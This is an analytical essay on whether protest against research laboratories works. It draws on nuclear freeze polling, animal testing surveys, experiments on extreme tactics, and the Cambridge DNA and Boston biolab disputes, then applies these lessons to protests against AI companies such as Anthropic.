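In May 1982 a poll by The New York Times and CBS News found that 72% of Americans favoured a freeze on nuclear weapons by both superpowers. Other polls over the next two years found similar majorities. But most people opposed a freeze when the pollsters said it would leave the Soviet Union somewhat stronger, which suggests that much of the support depended on the two sides staying roughly equal.

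Ten states, with about a quarter of the country's population, voted on a freeze that autumn. Wisconsin approved it in September by about three to one. In November, eight of the other nine states approved it too, and only Arizona rejected it. The measures were advisory, so voters gave up nothing by voting yes.

California, where police had arrested more than a thousand people at Livermore that June, passed its freeze measure with only about 52% of the vote. This result gives no sign that the blockades helped the freeze campaign. It doesn't show that they hurt it either, because California differed from Wisconsin in many other ways, including how many people worked for defence contractors.

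The November 1980 vote in western Massachusetts is the best evidence that the nuclear freeze was popular before it was widely known. Few Americans had heard of the proposal by then, though local activists had canvassed for it. It won even in most of the towns that voted for Ronald Reagan on the same day.

The share of Americans who told Gallup pollsters that the country was spending too little on defence fell from about half in January 1981 to about one in six in November 1982. The freeze campaign grew during that time, but Reagan also increased the military budget, and the country went through a severe recession. Some people who wanted more spending in 1981 could have stopped wanting it because Reagan had provided it.

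The campaign therefore seems to have organised an existing majority more than it created one. That still mattered to politicians, who can ignore a vague preference more easily than a referendum result. But many people who wanted a freeze did not want it enough to choose a candidate based on it. Reagan opposed the freeze and carried 49 states in 1984.

### Americans and animal testing

Gallup has the longest American series on animal experiments. Every May since 2001 it has read people a list of practices, including "medical testing on animals", and asked whether they "personally believe" each one is "morally acceptable or morally wrong", regardless of whether it should be legal. In 2001, 65% called animal testing morally acceptable, according to Baptist Standard's *Gallup poll reveals Americans’ views on moral issues*, and 26% called it wrong, according to the Physicians Committee's *Medical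 Testing on Animals ‘Morally Wrong’ Say 44% of Americans* (2017). In May 2026, 45% called it acceptable and 48% called it wrong, the Miami Herald reported. The 45% was the lowest since the series began, according to the Washington Times (2026). Two advocacy groups published some of the readings in between, in Faunalytics' *Four Moral Issues Sharply Divide People in the U.S* and NAVS's *Recent Gallup Poll Shows the Movement Towards Compassion Continues to Grow*.

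| Year | Morally acceptable | Morally wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 65% | 26% |
| 2010 | 59% | 34% |
| 2023 | 48% | 48% |
| 2025 | 47% | 47% |
| 2026 | 45% | 48% |

The drop in the last year is too small to mean much, since Gallup (2026) surveyed 1,001 adults, with a margin of error of four percentage points. The 20-point fall since 2001 is far larger than that margin. As of 2025, medical testing on animals was the only practice on Gallup's list that had become steadily and significantly less acceptable, while Americans had become more accepting of most of the others.

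Campaigners can reasonably claim some credit for the fall, since they wanted it and have publicised animal experiments for decades. But the same movement campaigned hard against fur, and American opinion on that hardly changed. In 2010, 60% thought it morally acceptable to buy and wear fur, and 57% did in 2026, according to Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*. If protest had made people care more about animals in general, fur would probably have become less acceptable too.

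Frank Newport reviewed the series up to 2025 in Gallup's *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors* and found that young adults were less accepting of animal testing than older people but the most accepting of fur. Their objection to testing therefore probably doesn't come from a broad belief in animal rights. Some may think that scientists no longer need animals, or may trust medical research less.

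The timing does not suggest that laboratory protests changed opinion either. The worst attacks on American researchers came between 2006 and 2009. Acceptance of animal testing fell by 6 points from 2001 to 2010 and by another 14 from 2010 to 2026, a slightly faster yearly rate. Republicans used to be much more accepting of it than Democrats, but they have moved towards the Democrats' view, and by 2026 the gap was 8 points. Masked activists seem unlikely to have won over many Republicans. The White Coat Waste Project's complaints about taxpayers' money may have persuaded some, but that is a different kind of campaign. Newport acknowledged that "we don't fully understand the reasons" why people change their minds on moral questions.

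Other pollsters have worded questions about animal research differently and got different answers. When the Pew Research Center asked in 2018 whether people favoured or opposed "the use of animals in scientific research", 47% were in favour and 52% were opposed. Pew's wording includes research with no medical purpose, which is harder to defend.

In June 2026, less than a month after Gallup's latest poll, Ipsos surveyed 2,011 adults for Oregon Voices for Biomedical Research, a group that supports animal research. Ipsos told them how animals help scientists understand diseases and check that medicines are safe, and said that this did not include testing make-up. *Most Americans Support Vet-Supervised Animal Research* (Ipsos, 2026) reports that most supported it. Both polls may be accurate, because people who dislike a practice by name can accept it when they hear the reasons for it.

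### Did violence increase support for research in Britain?

Britain had the worst attacks, so it should be the best place to look for a backlash. In the spring of 2003, at the height of the campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences, Gallup asked people in Britain, the United States and Canada whether medical testing on animals was morally acceptable. Kiefer's *Americans, Britons at Odds on Animal Testing* reports that 63% of Americans found it acceptable, while most people in Britain called it wrong. Three years of beatings, car burnings and threats had evidently not persuaded most Britons that animal testing was acceptable. But a single poll can't show whether they had felt the same before the campaign began.

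The firm now called Ipsos carried out a longer British series of twelve surveys between 1999 and 2012, according to its *Views on the use of animals in scientific research*. The Coalition for Medical Progress, which promoted animal research, paid for the surveys in 2002 and 2005, when the attacks were at their worst, and the government took over the funding in 2006. The firm began a new series with different questions in 2014, so its results cannot be compared with the earlier ones.

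In the first survey of the new series, 68% of 969 people could accept the use of animals in medical research where there was no alternative (Department for Business, Innovation and Skills, *Public attitudes to animal testing*, 2014). The proportion was still around two-thirds in 2016 and 2018. This statement is much easier to agree with than Gallup's because it rules out cosmetics testing and unnecessary experiments. A person could agree with it and still think it wrong to make animals suffer.

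The 2018 survey is the latest in the series. In *Medicine*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, Clark (2025) said that the series had stopped during the pandemic. The British government therefore published its 2025 strategy for replacing animal experiments without a recent survey of its own on public attitudes to them.

Observers at the time believed the violence had backfired. In May 2006 The Daily Telegraph ran the headline "Public turns on animal terrorists", and Houlton, writing in Pharmaceutical Executive that year, reported that most people regarded the worst offenders as terrorists. Activists disagreed. Pincock reported in *Research winning war with extremists, says group* that Mel Broughton of SPEAK told 150 protesters in Hull that "we have huge public support".

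Broughton and his opponents could both find supporting evidence because attitudes to the activists and attitudes to animal research are different things. A person who thinks that grave robbers belong in prison may still dislike experiments on monkeys. Disgust at the activists probably made it easier for ministers to pass tougher laws and for Pro-Test to fill a street in Oxford, but it may not have converted anyone to animal research. Polls showed support for such research falling by about 2012, when the violence had mostly stopped, so if the attacks did win it supporters, some of them did not stay.

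The attackers may not have cared about public opinion. First Things' *Animal Rights Terrorism Backfiring in UK* (2006) argued that they had no interest in opinion polls and were trying to stop, by any means necessary, what they saw as torture. That fits the Huntingdon campaign, whose organisers needed to frighten a few hundred companies rather than persuade the British public.

### How people react to extreme protests

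Experiments are better than these polls at showing cause and effect. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, with 3,399 participants in total, according to *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (Dolan, 2020). The participants were Americans recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some learned about a moderate protest and others about an extreme one, and all then rated how much they supported the movement. The causes included animal rights (represented by a fictional group), opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump.

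Feinberg and colleagues called a protest extreme if people saw it as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. That definition covers blocking a highway as well as arson, so it would probably cover the sit-ins at Livermore too.

The extreme protest reduced support for the movement in all six experiments, and for the cause itself in five. The researchers traced the effect to identification, meaning how far people felt they had something in common with the protesters. Participants judged the extreme actions immoral, which made them feel less connected to the activists and less willing to support them.

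People who already agreed with the protesters reacted in much the same way. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, conservatives supported the anti-abortion movement less after reading that its activists had blocked a clinic entrance, and liberals turned against anti-Trump protesters who had blocked cars heading to a rally. Feinberg told Dolan that the extreme anti-Trump protests even made people more willing to support Trump.

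Activists do not seem to expect this. In a small pilot study of 121 activists, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, and most thought such tactics would increase popular support. Faunalytics' *Extreme And Effective Aren't The Same* adds that the activists who were most confident that extreme tactics would get attention did not expect them to win converts, so some may knowingly accept the trade-off.

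### Can extremists help moderates?

Two of the same researchers later found that extreme tactics can increase support for more moderate groups in the same movement. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, asked participants about two groups in the same movement, one after the other. They varied the description of the first group but always described the second, a peaceful one, in the same way. Any difference in ratings of the second group must therefore have come from what participants had read about the first.

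The first experiment had 1,116 participants and concerned farm animals, not laboratories. Some participants read about activists who held marches and teach-ins. Others read about activists who blocked meat producers' offices and poured blood and entrails over delivery trucks. Some of these activists advocated violence against farmers. The researchers also varied whether the activists wanted to improve conditions on farms or end all human use of animal products for food. Everyone then read about People Against Cruelty to Animals, which sang, chanted and gave speeches outside factory farms.

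Radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99 on a seven-point scale, which agrees with the 2020 experiments, but raised support for the peaceful group from 5.01 to 5.25. A second experiment, with 1,656 participants, produced the same pattern for climate activists. When one group threw stones at the cars of fossil fuel employees, support for a peaceful group rose from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale, and people were slightly more willing to attend the peaceful group's events or sign its petitions.

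These gains are small, each about a seventh of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's answers vary. In the animal experiment, the radical group lost about four times as much support as the peaceful group gained.

Simpson and colleagues explain the gain as a contrast effect. After reading about the radicals' use of entrails, people saw the chanting moderates as less radical, identified with them more and supported them more. The radicals' tactics mattered much more than their demands. A group that demanded an end to all animal farming but campaigned peacefully did little to make the moderates look better.

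In the animal experiment, support for the peaceful group rose from 4.90 to 5.32 when the radical group had a modest goal, but only from 5.12 to 5.17 when the radical group wanted to abolish animal farming. The difference between those increases could be due to chance, and it was even less clear in the climate experiment. But it is a reason for caution in applying the results to laboratory protests, where many of the most militant activists were abolitionists.

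The two sets of findings are fairly consistent in suggesting that extreme tactics hurt the people who use them and may slightly help their more moderate allies. They are less consistent about support for the cause. The 2020 experiments mostly found that extreme protest reduced it, while Simpson and colleagues found no such harm, for instance in people's willingness to eat less meat. Everyone in the later experiments also read about a peaceful group with similar aims, which may have undone some of the damage.

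Simpson and colleagues warn that their design made participants more likely to see a contrast between the two groups. Participants read about both groups within minutes, and nobody tried to persuade them that the groups were the same, as a movement's opponents often do in real campaigns. Moderates can respond to such efforts by publicly breaking with the militants, as the British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection did with the Animal Liberation Front. The break may have protected the Union's reputation, but there is no poll to show whether it did.

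### Attention outside the experiment

Participants in an experiment learn about a protest whatever form it takes, but in real life a polite picket may get no coverage while a blockade gets on the evening news. Ozden criticizes experiments on this basis in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, arguing that an extreme protest may win less support from each person who hears about it and still do more for a cause, because many more people hear about it.

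Attention from an extreme protest helps a cause only if people who hear about the protest end up more favourable to the cause than people who hear nothing. If the news makes them more hostile, a bigger audience makes things worse. Extra attention is most useful to a cause that people would support if they thought about it. The referendums showed that the nuclear freeze was such a cause. Animal research is a harder case because people's survey answers depend so much on which facts they have just heard.

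Reactions can also change with time. In April 2023 the British group Animal Rising disrupted the Grand National, the country's biggest horse race, to draw attention to factory farming and other uses of animals. At first, people who knew about the protest had more negative attitudes towards animals, according to *Better for Animals*, a review of the evidence by Animal Charity Evaluators. Months later those attitudes had improved, and Animal Rising had gained donations and recruits. An experiment that ended after ten minutes would have recorded only the backlash. But other things could have influenced attitudes in those months, so the recovery may have had little to do with the protest.

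Surveying only sympathisers can give a misleading picture of public opinion. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* describes an experiment with 4,757 people who all already cared more than average about animals. Even among them, blockades of KFC drive-throughs did worse than other protests, and the researchers expected the general public would have reacted more negatively.

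Researchers disagree just as much about recent climate protests. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, a study of German news, notes that some research found less support for activists or their policies after disruptive protests, while other research found no harm or even greater concern about the climate. The studies with conflicting results often used different methods.

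Some economists and political scientists have looked for real events that resemble an experiment. They often use rain, which keeps protesters at home in some places and not in others for reasons unrelated to politics. If places that were dry on the day of a protest later vote differently from similar places where it rained, the protest is a likely reason. *Do Protests Work*, a critical review on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines several studies of American protests, including one of the conservative Tea Party rallies of 2009. That study found that places with good weather had larger rallies and more Republican votes the following year.

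The method needs protests in hundreds of places on the same day. It might have worked for the freeze campaign, which had supporters all over the country, but it would be useless for a blockade in Livermore or a firebomb in Santa Cruz. Most people learned of those from a newspaper, so rain would not have affected whether they heard about them.

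## Does it matter whether protesters call research wrong or dangerous?

The difference matters mainly because a laboratory can answer a fear of accidents by making its work safer, while someone who thinks the work itself is wrong will usually be satisfied only if it stops. Warnings of danger led to public hearings and strict conditions for genetic research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and delayed a virus laboratory in Boston for years, but both kinds of research eventually went ahead.

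### The two arguments

A moral objection to animal experiments might be that it is wrong to harm an animal for the benefit of others. Since the experiments do this, they are wrong even if the cages are clean and the scientists are skilled. A pacifist can make the same argument about nuclear weapons, starting from the premise that it is wrong to prepare to kill a city's people.

A risk-based objection to a virus laboratory needs more premises. The first is that it is wrong to expose people to a serious danger without a good enough reason. The second is that an accident at the laboratory could infect people nearby, and the third is that the likely benefits of the research do not justify that danger. The conclusion is that the laboratory should not open, at least not at the proposed site or under the proposed rules.

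The argument that research is wrong and the argument that it is dangerous both start from a moral premise, but the second also depends on facts that a laboratory can change. The laboratory can install air filters, give up the most hazardous experiments or move somewhere with fewer neighbours. Outside reviewers can also check whether the danger is as great as critics believe. The argument that animal experiments are wrong also depends on a fact, that they harm animals, but scientists can change that only by no longer harming them.

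*Dangerous Science*, a book on science policy, also separates research that threatens people's physical safety from research that threatens a society's ethical norms. It recommends assessing risks and benefits broadly to design experiments that avoid both problems. This is sensible advice for physical dangers, but it is less likely to help with someone who thinks no benefit could justify the experiment.

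### Deterrence and consent

Nuclear deterrence makes it harder to separate the objection that research is wrong from the objection that it is dangerous. Livermore's scientists defended their weapons as a way to prevent war, and that defense depends on whether the weapons make war less likely.

A protester can refuse to discuss whether deterrence works, because if it is wrong even to threaten to destroy a city, deterrence is wrong either way. Marylia Kelley of Tri-Valley CAREs told Physics Today that she had concluded it would be immoral for anyone to use nuclear weapons "under any circumstance". But a protester who takes this position has to accept that, if the weapons designers are right about deterrence, getting rid of the weapons might lead to more deaths.

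Campaigners can avoid that difficulty by also arguing that deterrence is dangerous. Tri-Valley CAREs, for example, says on its website that nuclear weapons make people less secure. The two claims support the same demand but depend on different evidence. Another century without a nuclear war would weaken the claim about security but would not affect Kelley's moral view.

Consent is another hard case. Suppose a laboratory proves that its chance of causing an outbreak is one in a million each year. A neighbour might still object that nobody asked her. Her objection is moral, because she thinks other people have no right to gamble with her health, so a better air filter would not resolve it. But the laboratory may not have to close, because she could agree to the risk or accept the result of a fair vote.

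Even after a fair vote, the people who lost have to live with a danger they rejected, and an epidemic would spread to towns that had no vote. So the consent objection is a moral one that a laboratory can sometimes meet without stopping its research, though rarely to everyone's satisfaction.

### Recruiting strangers and friends

Calling research wrong may recruit more people than calling it dangerous. The sociologist James Jasper uses the term "moral shock" for an event or image so disturbing that it moves strangers to join a cause. The photographs of the Silver Spring monkeys and the stolen videotapes from Pennsylvania probably had this effect on many people.

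Jasper and Poulsen (1995) compared how people had come to join animal rights and anti-nuclear protests, using surveys taken at three demonstrations. *Selection and Response Bias in Protest Surveys* (Walgrave and Verhulst, 2011) lists how many people answered at each. In 1984, 273 people answered at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power plant in California. In 1988, 270 answered at a protest against animal experiments in New York, and 30 at one in Berkeley.

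Animal rights protesters were less likely than anti-nuclear protesters to say that family, friends or earlier activism had been a reason for taking part. They had often joined directly in response to shocking pictures or words. Anti-nuclear groups relied more on people who already knew one another. Jasper and Poulsen concluded that a movement without such networks may need moral shocks to reach strangers, and that the best ones use a powerful symbol to convey a whole argument at once.

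The finding about networks fits what happened at Livermore, where the blockaders organised into affinity groups. But Diablo Canyon is a power plant, and people may join campaigns against a nearby reactor and a weapons laboratory for different reasons. The surveys were also four years apart. The anti-nuclear movement had a longer recent history of mass protest, so its newcomers may have been more likely to know an activist already. The study therefore can't show that moral objections in general recruit strangers better than warnings of danger do.

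Jasper and Poulsen also acknowledged that their method does not produce a representative sample, although they handed out questionnaires in every part of each crowd and saw no obvious bias. Walgrave and Verhulst criticise them for not explaining their sampling further, and could find no response rate. The survey also relied on protesters' own explanations of why they came, and someone who went along with a friend might prefer to say that a photograph persuaded them.

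Shock may be a poor way to keep activists once they have joined. Wrenn's (2013) research review, *Resonance of Moral Shocks in Abolitionist Animal Rights Advocacy*, noted that others had questioned how well shock works. The Vegan Society's *Shocked or Satiated?* describes Wrenn's later email interviews with 25 animal rights activists. Many thought disturbing images were useful for reaching the public, but most of the experienced activists avoided viewing them to protect themselves from distress and burnout.

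A settled moral conviction seems to keep people protesting longer than a shock does. Religious protesters have returned to the gates of the Livermore laboratory on Good Friday for more than forty years, although the laboratory has given them no reason to expect success. People who came only because they feared an accident would have had less reason to return once the laboratory had fixed the hazard.

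### Cambridge pauses genetic research

Biologists were the first to worry about recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 one scientist planned to put a virus that causes tumours in some animals into a bacterium, but dropped the plan after a colleague objected. In 1974 molecular biologists called for a pause in certain experiments while they discussed safeguards.

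In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research at a containment level called P3. P3 laboratories restrict who can enter and keep their air pressure low so that air flows inward. Some of the university's own biologists objected, and the Cambridge city council held a public hearing on 23 June, the day NIH released its safety guidelines for the research. Residents picketed city hall with signs reading "No Recombination Without Representation", according to Cambridge Day (2026). The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who loathed Harvard, warned that something might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein".

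On 7 July the council voted 5 to 4 to halt P3 and more hazardous research for three months, Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) reported. The council later extended the halt by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. Experiments that NIH considered less dangerous continued.

The council also wanted a panel to study the question. The city manager, Sullivan (1976), explained in a letter to the council that he had rejected a panel of supporters and opponents because they would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He had also rejected a panel of scientists because the dispute had begun among scientists and few of them would be impartial. He chose nine residents, including a structural engineer, a nun, a nurse and a former mayor, and asked them whether P3 research might harm public health in the city.

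That question left out much of what critics cared about. That October, the Harvard Crimson editorial *DNA There Is Time to Think* (1976) argued for keeping the ban on grounds of both danger and ethics, and proposed moving the research to a single remote site. The move would have protected Cambridge from an accident without addressing the objection that creating new organisms was wrong.

Park and Thacher (1977), in *Dealing With Experts*, report that the panel heard 75 hours of testimony over more than four months. In December its members recommended letting the research proceed under stricter rules than NIH required. They did not accept assurances from Harvard and NIH scientists that the federal guidelines were more than adequate. But they wrote that the dispute raised "profound philosophical issues that extend beyond the scope of our charge".

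At the council's meeting on 7 February 1977, Vellucci proposed banning the research completely. When that failed, he joined the other eight councillors in approving the panel's rules but filed an affidavit recording his opposition, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made laboratories train their staff, test the organisms they created for resistance to antibiotics, and try to detect any that survived in workers' intestines. It created a city committee to review every proposal. A laboratory that broke the rules faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close it. The ordinance also banned experiments that NIH rated above a specified hazard level. If NIH later relaxed its safety requirements for an experiment, the city committee still had to approve the work.

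These were substantial concessions, and scientists on both sides respected the process. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, two Harvard scientists who disagreed about the research, both praised the panel in an interview with The Harvard Crimson. Ordinary residents had shown that they could judge a technical dispute. The experts' disagreement helped, because the panel could hear qualified scientists challenge each other. Without such critics, residents would have found it much harder to know which assurances to doubt.

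People with broader objections got much less. Park and Thacher thought the eventual uses of genetic engineering were probably a graver threat than a laboratory accident. The panel had no authority to rule on that, and the research it allowed became the basis of an industry. According to Cambridge Day, the city's committee still exists, 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits, and the research has caused no known public health crisis. The safety campaign had helped to produce clear rules, which Sam Lipson, who chairs the committee, says were part of what attracted the genetic engineering company Biogen to the city in 1983.

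### Boston's virus laboratory

Boston University had to wait much longer. Saris (2013) recounts most of the history in *Allen et al v. National Institutes of Health et al*, the federal ruling that eventually went against the laboratory's opponents. In September 2003 NIH granted the university's medical centre $128 million for a laboratory in the densely populated South End and Roxbury neighbourhoods. Scientists there would study pathogens such as Ebola, some of them at biosafety level 4, the highest containment level, meant for deadly diseases with no treatment.

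Residents fought the project in state and federal court. In August 2006 a state judge ruled the university's environmental report inadequate because it had not considered what would happen if a contagious pathogen escaped, or whether an escape would do less harm in a less crowded place. NIH and the university agreed to a second, broader review, according to Miller's *Boston biolab plan will be reassessed*. In November 2007 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, called NIH's first draft of that review "not sound and credible".

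NIH appointed another panel of experts, and its consultants spent four years on a new 2,700-page assessment. They studied 13 pathogens and more than 300 possible incidents, from a worker's needle prick to an earthquake that destroyed the building. They then compared Boston with a suburban site in Massachusetts and a rural one in New Hampshire.

The consultants found the risk only slightly greater in Boston than in the other two towns. One reason was that many people commute to and from those towns, so an infection could easily spread beyond them. The disease most likely to pass from an infected worker to the public was the 1918 strain of influenza, and the consultants expected this to happen once in 550 to 16,000 years. Over the laboratory's planned 50-year life, that is a chance of roughly 0.3% to 9%.

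The consultants concluded that such an infection was unlikely, which is true even if the chance is 9%. But a resident could accept every calculation in the assessment and still think 9% is far too high for a disease that killed tens of millions of people. How much danger neighbours should have to accept is a moral and political question that the experts had no special authority to answer.

Judge Saris did not have to answer that question either, because federal environmental law required only that NIH take a "hard look" at the consequences of its decision. She ruled in September 2013 that it had. She acknowledged that residents had understandable concerns about putting the laboratory in a crowded area, but the law did not require NIH to choose the safest site. If a challenge to its report succeeded, the agency could therefore respond by writing a better report.

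Residents were also at a disadvantage because they could not read all the evidence. NIH gave the judge a secret assessment of the threat from terrorists and malicious employees. By one method, Boston was the most likely of the three sites to attract terrorists, though the consultants thought extra security would make the risk essentially the same at all three. Publishing the assessment might have helped someone attack a virus laboratory, but keeping it secret meant that residents could not challenge its conclusions.

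The city's public health commission gave its final approval in December 2017 (The Boston Globe, *Research On the World’s Deadliest Microbes will soon begin*, 2017). The building had been mostly empty since 2008 (The Boston Globe, *BU Lab will Begin Studying Deadly Viruses*, 2017). The residents delayed the most dangerous research for about nine years and forced NIH to examine risks it had neglected.

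The risk assessment that opponents won also became one of the university's best arguments. When the city considered an ordinance on level 4 research, a lawyer for the university called the assessment "by far the most comprehensive ever performed for a biological research facility" (Jaffe, in *Testimony of Seth Jaffe on Behalf of Boston University*). In *The Whale and the Reactor*, Winner (1988) argues that risk assessment tends to support new technologies and existing industries. The Boston case partly supports this criticism, although an earlier review by independent experts had embarrassed NIH and helped keep the building empty.

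Some of the opponents' complaints were about fairness and weapons research rather than accidents. One opponent wrote in HuffPost that the neighbourhoods closest to the laboratory were among Boston's poorer ones, and that scientists would undoubtedly use it for weapons research. The assessment did examine fairness, and found that 53% of census districts within ten kilometres of the Boston site had more poverty than the national average, compared with 24% near the suburban site and none near the rural one. But an estimate of how often a worker might prick a finger does not address the objection that developing biological weapons is wrong.

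### The Livermore incinerator

At Livermore, Tri-Valley CAREs objected to the laboratory's work as both wrong and dangerous, and had more success with the argument about danger. In the 1980s the laboratory planned a huge incinerator for radioactive and toxic waste. The group fought it as a hazard to people living nearby, and the laboratory dropped the plan. Kelley told Physics Today that laboratory officials credited the group. Tri-Valley CAREs' *40 @ 40* (2023) says the group also got the laboratory's existing incinerator shut down permanently.

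Kelley thinks nuclear weapons are immoral, but residents could oppose burning radioactive waste near their homes without agreeing with her. The laboratory could give up the incinerator and still design warheads. In 2019 it was working on the W87-1 warhead, which Kelley described as a completely new design.

Campaigning about local hazards also made the group useful to officials. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave twenty of its members an award for helping to clean up the laboratory's contaminated sites, including their work to make sure that plutonium did not endanger residents. The agency probably would not have given them an award for opposing nuclear weapons.

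The group did not win every argument about waste. In June 1999 California approved a large new complex for treating nuclear waste at Livermore over the group's objections. Kelley (1999) complained about the decision in *Lab to Build Nuclear Waste Complex Without Environmental Review*. As long as the laboratory worked with radioactive materials, it would produce waste that had to go somewhere, so stopping one way of handling the waste did not stop the laboratory from producing it.

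Kelley does claim one success against a weapon. She said the group was "a huge part" of the reason the government never developed a nuclear bomb for destroying underground targets, which Congress debated in 2002 and 2003. She is not a neutral judge, and many others opposed the bomb. Still, the outcome suggests that campaigners can sometimes defeat a particular weapon even when they cannot stop a laboratory from designing others.

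### Moral objections that allow a compromise

Moral protest sometimes leaves room for negotiation, as the American animal welfare laws of 1985 show. Much of the outrage behind them was about unnecessary suffering, which Congress could address with regulation. The belief that it is wrong to make animals suffer needlessly is a moral objection, but a laboratory can partly meet it with painkillers and bigger cages. Those measures do not satisfy abolitionists, who want animal research to end. A laboratory's chance of reaching an agreement with its critics therefore depends less on whether their objection is moral than on whether they would accept anything short of stopping the research.

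Many animal rights activists were more willing to compromise than their slogans implied. *An Attitude Survey of Animal Rights Activists*, which surveyed 402 activists at a 1990 rally in Washington, found considerable disagreement over laboratory break-ins. Faunalytics' *Signs Of Change Within The Animal Rights Movement* describes a 1996 follow-up in which support for break-ins had fallen and most activists backed a ten-point proposal to reduce tensions with researchers. In 1990, 54% had called animal research the most important issue, but by 1996 farming had replaced it, which may have made compromise with scientists easier to accept.

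People who warn of danger can be just as unwilling to compromise. Vellucci still wanted a complete ban after the panel he had helped create found a way for the research to continue. At Rothamsted, activists set out to destroy genetically modified wheat because they feared it would contaminate other crops.

Protesters who object to a risk can also reasonably refuse to compromise when no known precaution is good enough. Cambridge allowed most genetic research under conditions but banned the most hazardous experiments. If a possible accident were bad enough and nobody knew how to prevent it, people who thought the work was dangerous would demand that it stop, just as people who thought it was wrong would. Many AI protesters call for a halt because of the risk. A laboratory might still persuade those worried about danger by finding a way to make the work safe, but it would have to do so before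 continuing.

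## What carries over to AI laboratories, and what does not?

Many AI employees already believe that their work could be catastrophic, so protesters have less persuading to do than the people who blockaded Livermore did. But these employees also have a reason to carry on, since a less careful rival would take their place if they stopped. Several other differences between AI companies and the older laboratories also make protest harder.

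| Condition | Weapons laboratories | Animal research laboratories | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners and funders | Government money, often with a university in charge | Universities, public grants and private firms | Investors and paying customers; Anthropic now has public shareholders |
| Leaving and replacing staff | Secret work made it hard to change jobs | Other scientists continued the work of those who stopped | Staff can join a rival or start one; the best are scarce |
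| Do staff share the protesters' fear? | Few did | Few did, though many had doubts about particular experiments | Many do, including some executives |
| Would rivals continue? | Yes, above all the Soviet Union | Yes, in other universities and countries | Yes, in the United States and China |
| Pictures of the harm | Hiroshima | Injured animals | None of the harm that protesters fear most |
| Benefit to the public | Safety, if deterrence worked | Medical treatments, often years later | A product that hundreds of millions of people use |
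| Strategic value to a state | Very high | Enough for Britain to rescue one company | High, and probably rising |

### Staff who already fear the technology

A protester at Livermore had to argue against the belief that nuclear weapons prevented war. An AI protester can often skip that step, because the heads of the leading companies have compared AI with nuclear war as a threat to humanity. The protester only has to argue that building more powerful AI is a poor response to that danger.

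Some employees seem to have reached that point without help. In November 2026, Jasmine Sun reported in The New York Times that anxious staff at Anthropic had begun asking whether the company should stop training better models now, even if competitors would not (quoted in Tadepalli 2026, *The pro-Anthropic protest*). At Livermore in the 1980s, even the one employee who dissented in public argued only about how to keep old weapons reliable.

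Many AI protesters also have friends at the companies, whereas Gusterson had to move to Livermore to make friends with weapons scientists. An activist named Hu said of Anthropic's staff, "It's conflicting because we actually like these people." Elliot Callender, who is on hunger strike outside Anthropic, has talked with several employees and says they were sympathetic, according to InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026). Their sympathy is weak evidence, since most people would be kind to someone who had not eaten for days.

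AI workers have been willing to object in public, at least to military work. Futurism's *Against the Machine* reports that nearly 1,000 people at OpenAI and Google signed an open letter asking their employers to refuse Pentagon demands to use AI for mass surveillance. But they asked the companies to refuse one use of AI, which is a much smaller request than to stop developing it.

An AI researcher can also leave more easily than a weapons designer could, because other companies want the same skills. But this may make resignations less useful to protesters. Former OpenAI employees who left over the company's direction, for example, founded Anthropic, another AI laboratory. Staff may not keep their bargaining power for long, either. If AI takes over much of the research, as protesters against recursive self-improvement fear, companies will need fewer of the people protesters are trying to persuade.

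There are two further reasons to doubt that shared fear makes employees easy to win over. Isaac Trotts left Livermore after learning something new about his job from activists' documents, but AI researchers usually know more about the dangers of their systems than protesters do. And as at Livermore, the people most troubled by the work may never have applied, while those who remain have already heard that AI could kill everyone and found a reason to stay.

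### "Better us than a rival"

The reason is usually some version of this argument. Someone will soon build very powerful AI whether or not this company does. A careful developer is less likely to cause a catastrophe than a careless one, but it can influence events only if it stays among the leaders, which takes money and ever better models. Someone who fears AI should therefore help the careful company win.

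Sun reported that when staff suggested stopping, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged them to stop listening to outside activists and said the company could pace itself without "shooting itself in the foot". In Sun's summary of the strategy, Anthropic had to keep winning to keep the world safe, because its competitors would not stop.

The argument for deterrence worked in much the same way at Livermore, where it turned a moral dispute into one about Soviet intentions. AI executives can agree that the technology is dangerous and then argue about what competitors will do. In one respect, their argument withstands criticism better than deterrence did. A protester who persuades an employee that AI is more dangerous than she thought may also convince her that it is more important for careful people to be in charge.

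This argument has weak points. Its first premise is partly self-fulfilling, because every company that races gives the others a reason to race. Its second premise assumes that care makes a large difference. If nobody yet knows how to control an AI much more capable than humans, a careful company could cause the same disaster as a careless one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who joined the July 2026 march, takes that view in a book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic develops AI for commercial and strategic reasons rather than the ones it gives, and that its staff should reconsider that work or demand much stronger governance.

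Protesters do not have to refute the argument that stopping alone would help rivals, because they can ask every side to stop. Randall Forsberg's nuclear freeze proposal answered the charge of one-sided disarmament by asking both superpowers to stop. The organisers of Stop the AI Race similarly ask each chief executive to promise to pause if the others do. An employee could support that promise without wanting the company to lose. But the promise commits an executive to very little while any competitor refuses to make it, and there are more competitors now than there were superpowers. An American law could bind all the American companies, but not the Chinese ones.

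### Customers and governments

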